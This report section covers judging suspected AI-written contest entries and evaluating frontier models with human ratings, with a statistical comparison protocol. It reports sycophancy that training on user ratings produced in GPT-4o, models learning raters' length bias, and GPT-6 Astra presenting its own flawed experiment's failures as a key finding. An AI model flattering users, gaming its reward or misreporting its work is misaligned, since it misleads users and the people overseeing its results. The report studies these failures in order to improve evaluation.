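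Each judge should record scores and reasons independently, and the organiser should date and lock them before revealing anything about the authors. Judges can then say which entries they suspect and why. If someone makes an allegation later, these records will show what the judges valued before they had any reason to defend themselves. The organiser should not ask the same judges to score the winner again, because they now know about the allegation and have a reason to defend their decision. If the organiser needs a second opinion on quality, new judges should read the winner blind among other finalists.

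A detector is most useful between the shortlist and the announcement. The organiser should run every finalist through the same version with the same threshold, so that nobody is singled out for an unfamiliar style or name, and should not show the judges the results. If an entry is flagged, the organiser should speak privately with the writer and look at the drafts rather than disqualify the entry. Checking after the announcement can also hurt the other winners. In 2024 a poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore announced eight winners, then recalled the whole list after concluding, partly from two online detectors, that three of the entries were AI-generated.

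Draft evidence can also mislead, because a cheat could retype a chatbot's text in stages and an honest writer might save over every version. Nazir told a journalist that he writes by speech-to-text with little keyboard editing, and files made that way may look different from a typist's. Investigators should therefore ask about particular choices in the text as well as examine files, and should not treat missing drafts as proof of guilt. They should also have no stake in the award. The Caine Prize hired an outside specialist for the forensic work, but its interim director led the review. The Foundation ran its own review and consulted the judges whose choice was in question. Both conclusions may still be right, but an independent lead would have given critics less to object to.

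The organiser should decide in advance how strong the evidence must be to withdraw a prize, and should allow for an inconclusive finding. The published report should name the investigators, list the kinds of evidence they examined, give any detector's name, version and result, and include the author's reply, but it need not print private drafts. The Caine Prize's account of four documents and up to 27 hours gives readers more to assess than the Foundation's general description. From 2027 the Caine Prize will require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers, give its judges guidance on raising concerns, and publish its process for reviewing those concerns.

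If a review finds that an entry broke the rules, the organiser can withdraw the prize for that reason and leave the judges' original scores on the record.

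## Using human ratings to evaluate frontier models

AI companies collect human ratings all the time because much of what a frontier model produces, from wedding speeches to marketing plans, has no answer key. Most of this output is not art, but testing it involves the same choices as testing machine creativity, including what question to ask, who will judge, and what work to use for comparison. The tests can also go wrong in the same ways.

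| Kind of rating | What judges do | Who judges | What the organiser hides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public voting | Choose between two answers to their own prompt | Anyone who visits the site | The models' names | Voters may reward length and a cheerful tone |
| Professional comparison | Compare a model's finished work with a professional's | People in the same occupation | Who made each piece | Phrasing and formatting can reveal the maker |
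| Staff grading | Mark work against the standard for employees | The organisation's own staff | Unclear | There are few tasks, and graders may expect more of some models |
| Review of research ideas | Score written proposals | Researchers in the field | Who had the idea | A proposal can read better than it works |

### How public votes become a ranking

The best-known public test is LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model a score. If one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

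*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of the votes and a lead of 21 points to 53%. Because the calculation uses every vote at once, it can rank two models that were never compared directly, through the opponents they share. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin. Taste in fiction may not follow this pattern. Readers might prefer A's plain prose to B's, B's plots to C's and C's jokes to A's, and a single score for each model would hide these circular preferences.

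Arena's voters are self-selected and choose their own prompts, and nobody checks their expertise. In November 2025 the site added rankings by occupation, including one for writing, literature and language, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. These rankings group votes by the subject of the prompt rather than the occupation of the voter, so a high place in the writing ranking means that people who asked about writing, few of whom may be writers, liked the model's answers.

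Hiding the models' names does not always keep the voting blind, since a voter can ask a model what it is called. Arena discards votes from these conversations, which make up less than 4% of the total, and limits the number of votes from very common prompts. Since September 2025 it has also removed voters whose choices look arbitrary. These measures do not keep the voting blind when a regular user recognises a model by its style.

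In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests between models partway through, and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Perhaps those models continued the chat more smoothly because the earlier replies were in a style similar to their own. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

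### Length, polish and flattery

Voters also tend to favour longer answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site corrects for this. They add a term for the relative difference in length,

(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B),

to the equation that predicts each vote. For answers of 520 and 500 words, the term is about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 words it is 0.33, although the gap is again 20 words. Similar terms count headings, bold type and lists. The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, and the models' scores describe what remains once those effects are gone.

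When the team first published the correction in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had a far larger effect than formatting. These models are now obsolete, but the method is still useful.

The correction can remove too much or too little. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and correcting for length then removes some of the credit it earned for quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their analysis observational because nobody assigned the lengths at random. The correction also misses anything it does not measure, such as a confident opening sentence. Scale AI runs a rival public ranking, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists loading time among the ranking's corrections, because people may rate an answer lower if they have to wait for it.

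Flattery is harder to measure. In 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used an AI model to classify the tone of Arena's answers for *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because the models that gave more positive answers may also have been better or wordier. In the equation for predicting votes, the coefficient for a very positive tone fell from 0.042 to 0.029 after controlling for length and formatting, so those features accounted for about a third of the apparent effect. Length itself had a coefficient of 0.238.

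A warm tone is also not quite the same as flattery, since a model can cheerfully tell a poet that the second stanza fails, or praise it in a flat tone. Voters did not always prefer warmth either, and very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people who ask a chatbot to insult them and dislike a half-hearted attempt.

### Testing many variants in private

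Companies can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 variants there shortly before it released Llama 4, and that a company could choose to publish only its best result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking. Reporting only the best of several models raises the same problem as showing judges only a program's best poems.

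Some of the advantage comes from luck. If a model has *n* votes against opponents of similar strength, chance will typically shift its score by about 347/√*n* points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. If a company enters 27 identical copies and each gets 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring copy will, on average, score about 22 points too high, which implies that it would beat an identical model 53% of the time.

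Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores do not differ meaningfully. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still gains four places by luck.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh's team simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, which can't both be right. Arena objected that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulation assumes the variants differ. Arena estimates that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points. The formula above gives 14 points for identical copies, so Arena's estimate is about right if the gain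 comes only from luck.

The advantage from luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If 2,000 new votes are added to the winning copy's original 1,000, its 22-point bonus falls to about seven. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately, so a reader who wants to know how many attempts lie behind a score has to ask the company.

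If the variants really differ, the advantage does not fade. The Decoder quotes the view of Arena's operators that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is true if people prefer better answers. But Meta entered a special version of Llama 4, and in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. That version dropped in the ranking when Chen's team corrected for style and tone. Voters really did prefer it, but partly for reasons that would not make it more useful.

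### Professionals comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses judges who know the work. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which 220 are public. In one task, an accountant has to prepare a profit-and-loss report on a concert tour. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set the tasks and supplied the human versions. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared those versions with the models', all unlabelled. For each public task, three people graded each of three outputs from every model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

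The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Counting ties with wins favours the model. If two equally good professionals tied a tenth of the time, each would win or tie 55% of comparisons, so parity on this measure is above 50%.

Pairs of professional graders agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. Two people choosing at random in an even contest would agree at least 50% of the time, so agreement beyond chance was at most (0.71 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.42, about the same as for the experts who applied a creativity checklist to short stories. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only five points lower, but its agreement beyond chance was at most 0.32, about a quarter less than the professionals'.

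The judging was not completely blind, because the team removed the models' names from files but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which were both a fault and a clue to their source. The team could have asked graders afterwards which version they thought was the model's, then checked the answers as for fiction.

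Presentation also affected the results. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points after OpenAI gave it a general prompt to inspect its pages for layout errors and check its work. Most of the prompt is about formatting. Appearance is part of the job when a report goes to a client, so this gain is not simply bias. But graders preferred Claude mainly for appearance and GPT-5 mainly for accuracy, and a buyer cannot tell from one overall win rate which of the two a model offers. Asking graders about accuracy and presentation separately would show this.

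Having professionals grade at an hour per comparison is expensive, so others have used a model instead. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks, hiding who produced each answer and balancing the order in which answers appear. Gemini and two other model judges gave exactly the same verdict in 72% to 77% of cases. The judges are therefore consistent with one another, but they could share a bias, such as rating tidy slides too highly. OpenAI found that its own grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less well with professionals when it assessed strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own writing more highly. It is safer to use a judge from a company that has no model in the test, and to check a sample of its verdicts against those of experts.

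### Epoch's staff and their own jobs

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and the staff grade the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

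*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, defines a model's score as the share of items it meets on the rubric that Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 65% is still a fail, since Epoch would send the work back. This absolute standard is an advantage over a win rate, which shows whether one model beats another but not whether either is good enough.

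It is unclear whether the graders knew which model had produced each output. The account of the October round does not mention hiding this, so it is safer to treat the scores as unblinded. A grader who knows which model produced an output, and expects more of Claude, may read a doubtful item in its favour. Epoch could easily prevent this by giving the outputs random codes before grading. Knowing only that an AI had done the work would matter little, provided the graders were equally strict with all six models.

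The number of tasks is a separate problem. The October round had 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the average gap across 11 tasks would extend about 17 points either way. A 17-point lead would then be barely distinguishable from chance. More graders would not narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

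Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it. This keeps the test demanding but lowers the average score, so anyone comparing rounds should use only the tasks that appear in both.

The main strength of Epoch's approach is that the graders know the work well enough not to be misled by polished presentation. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little space to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A lay judge comparing two well-written reports could easily have counted that finding in the report's favor.

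### Research ideas before and after the work

An idea for an experiment is even easier to overrate, because nobody has tried it yet. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each. They generated more ideas with a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had an AI model rewrite both sets in a common style to make the source harder to guess. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas blind. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

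Selection gave the system some advantage, because it produced about 4,000 ideas per topic and kept the best, though only around 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. Most of the human writers came up with their idea on the spot for the study. Si's team also split the reviewers into two halves and compared which ideas each half ranked highest and lowest. The halves agreed 56% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Such low agreement makes individual scores unreliable, but averages over dozens of ideas can still show a real difference.

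In the 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each received one of the ideas at random, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. In new blind reviews, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, which now scored higher on many measures. With 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance, but the larger fall is good evidence that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas.

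Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about frontier models. Newer models may still propose ideas that look promising but aren't workable. Hong and colleagues found in October 2026 that the leading models could suggest good research directions but struggled to design experiments that could be run. Ratings of an idea should therefore be used only to support claims about how it reads, and an organiser who wants to claim more has to carry out at least a random sample of the ideas.

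### What carries over from art

Selection and unblinding can distort ratings of a spreadsheet as easily as ratings of a poem, but the label effect is probably weaker outside creative work. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong, Guo and colleagues showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article about health. A notice that AI had assisted lowered their ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and model judges also rated the article lower. The drop in human ratings was about half the average penalty for ChatGPT's creative writing. A smaller effect makes sense, since readers don't expect a news report to express sincere emotion. However, the study used only one article, and a notice about "assistance" is milder than one that names an AI as the author.

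Code and legal work differ from poems because parts of them have right answers. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a case cited in a legal brief exists or does not. Raters who judge only the overall impression can miss such things. Suppose that model A invents a case in 20% of its briefs and model B never does, that a quarter of the judges check the citations, and that those who find an invented case choose B. If everyone else prefers A's prose 60% of the time, A's share of the votes is

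0.6 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.25) = 0.57.

The model that makes up court cases wins by a wide margin. The organiser should therefore check the citations first, report the failures as a separate result, and use human raters for questions that checking can't settle, such as whether the argument is easy to follow. Code also needs human raters, because passing the tests does not show that another programmer could maintain it.

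Lay judges are a bigger risk for work such as contracts than for fiction or poetry, because they may mistakenly prefer a clear but unenforceable contract to an enforceable one. Preferring a simple poem to a subtle one is a matter of taste, which the organiser can report.

### When ratings become training data

Companies also use ratings to train their models. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters' choices depend on quality *q* and also on length *ℓ*, the reward model will learn something like

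reward = *q* + *γℓ*,

where *γ* is how much they favour length. Training raises whichever part is easier to raise, and it is easier to write more than to write better. In a test, the raters' bias distorts a score. In training, it changes what the model writes for everyone.

In the clearest public case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company blamed a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

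Arena's votes could have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from the site. Increasing that data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning a bias and how much from learning what users reasonably want.

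A prejudice against machine-like prose could pass into a model in the same way. If raters mark down long dashes because they associate them with AI, training will remove the dashes whether or not the prose improves. Judges in the next blind test will then find it harder to tell which text the model wrote, and the model's score may rise for that reason alone.

A test that uses the same raters as the training cannot reveal any of this, because the model has already learned what they like. The judges should be people whose ratings the company has not trained on. Arena has begun to add evidence from users' behaviour, and since June 2026 its ranking of AI agents has counted actions such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. Behaviour can mislead too, but keeping a draft shows a different kind of approval from choosing the livelier answer.

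### A protocol for comparing two models

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether model A or model B writes better short fiction for its readers. It decides that a true win rate of 53% is the smallest advantage worth acting on. For an 80% chance of telling 53% from 50% with a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, it needs about

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/0.03]² ≈ 2,200

independent comparisons. It needs more if each judge compares several pairs of stories or several judges read the same pair. With *J* judges, *P* pairs of stories and *N* comparisons in all, the standard error of A's share is roughly

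0.5 × √[*ρ*ⱼ/*J* + *ρ*ₚ/*P* + (1 − *ρ*ⱼ − *ρ*ₚ)/*N*],

where *ρ*ⱼ is the correlation between two choices by the same judge and *ρ*ₚ is the correlation between two judges' choices on the same pair. Plausible guesses are 0.05 and 0.10. They mean that A's long-run share would vary with a standard deviation of about 11 points from judge to judge and 16 points from pair to pair.

With these values, 360 judges and 1,200 pairs give the required precision if each judge compares ten pairs and three judges assess each pair. The table shows the totals for other win rates under the same design.

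| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed | Comparisons needed in this design |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 32,300 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 3,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,300 |
| 60% | 200 | 320 |

The publisher can then proceed as follows.

1. **Write the plan.** The main question is "Which story is better written?" and the main result is A's share of the answers. The publisher dates and publishes the plan before generating any stories, and runs a small pilot to check the two correlations.
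2. **Fix the models and prompts.** People who have no stake in either model write 1,200 story prompts, each asking for 500 to 700 words. The publisher uses the versions that customers can buy, with the same instructions and settings, and keeps the first output from each. A refusal counts as a loss.
3. **Prepare the stories.** A script puts both stories in the same plain type and removes any greeting or closing offer of help. Nobody edits the prose.
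4. **Recruit the judges.** The publisher wants to know what its readers like, so it recruits 360 of them. It excludes anyone who works for either company or has rated text for its training.
5. **Keep the judging blind.** Judges learn only that the stories come from different sources and that they will hear more at the end. A computer assigns the pairs at random and varies which story comes first.
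6. **Check for carelessness and recognition.** Each judge answers a simple question about one plot. An eleventh comparison repeats an earlier pair in the opposite order, and does not count towards the result. After the last story, judges say whether they thought they recognised a model, and which.
7. **Analyse judges and pairs, not just votes.** The margin of error comes from the formula above, with correlations estimated from the actual answers. The publisher reports the result for all judges as well as for those who passed the checks.

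If A wins 1,980 of the 3,600 comparisons, or 55%, and the guesses about the correlations are right, the 95% interval runs from 52.9% to 57.1%. Treating every vote as independent would give 53.4% to 56.6%, which is too narrow. The readers prefer A, but the test has not shown that either model writes well. To show that, the publisher would need to include human stories in the comparison.

Expert opinions might also be useful, but experts are harder to find. Thirty editors who each compared 40 pairs, with three editors per pair, could reliably detect a win rate of about 57% but not 53%. Giving each editor more pairs would barely help, because with so few editors, differences in their individual tastes account for most of the uncertainty. At the MFA experiment's rate of $75 for ten comparisons, hiring 360 experts to make ten comparisons each would cost $27,000.

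Finally, suppose that A's stories were longer on average, although both models kept within the limits. The publisher could correct for length afterwards, as Arena does, but an experiment would be more convincing. The publisher would ask both models for a 500-word and a 700-word version of each new story, then pair A's long version with B's short one in half the comparisons and do the reverse in the other half. If A wins 58% when its story is longer and 49% when it is shorter, the average, 53.5%, is A's share with the effect of length removed, and the extra 200 words add about 4.5 points to the share of whichever model writes them.
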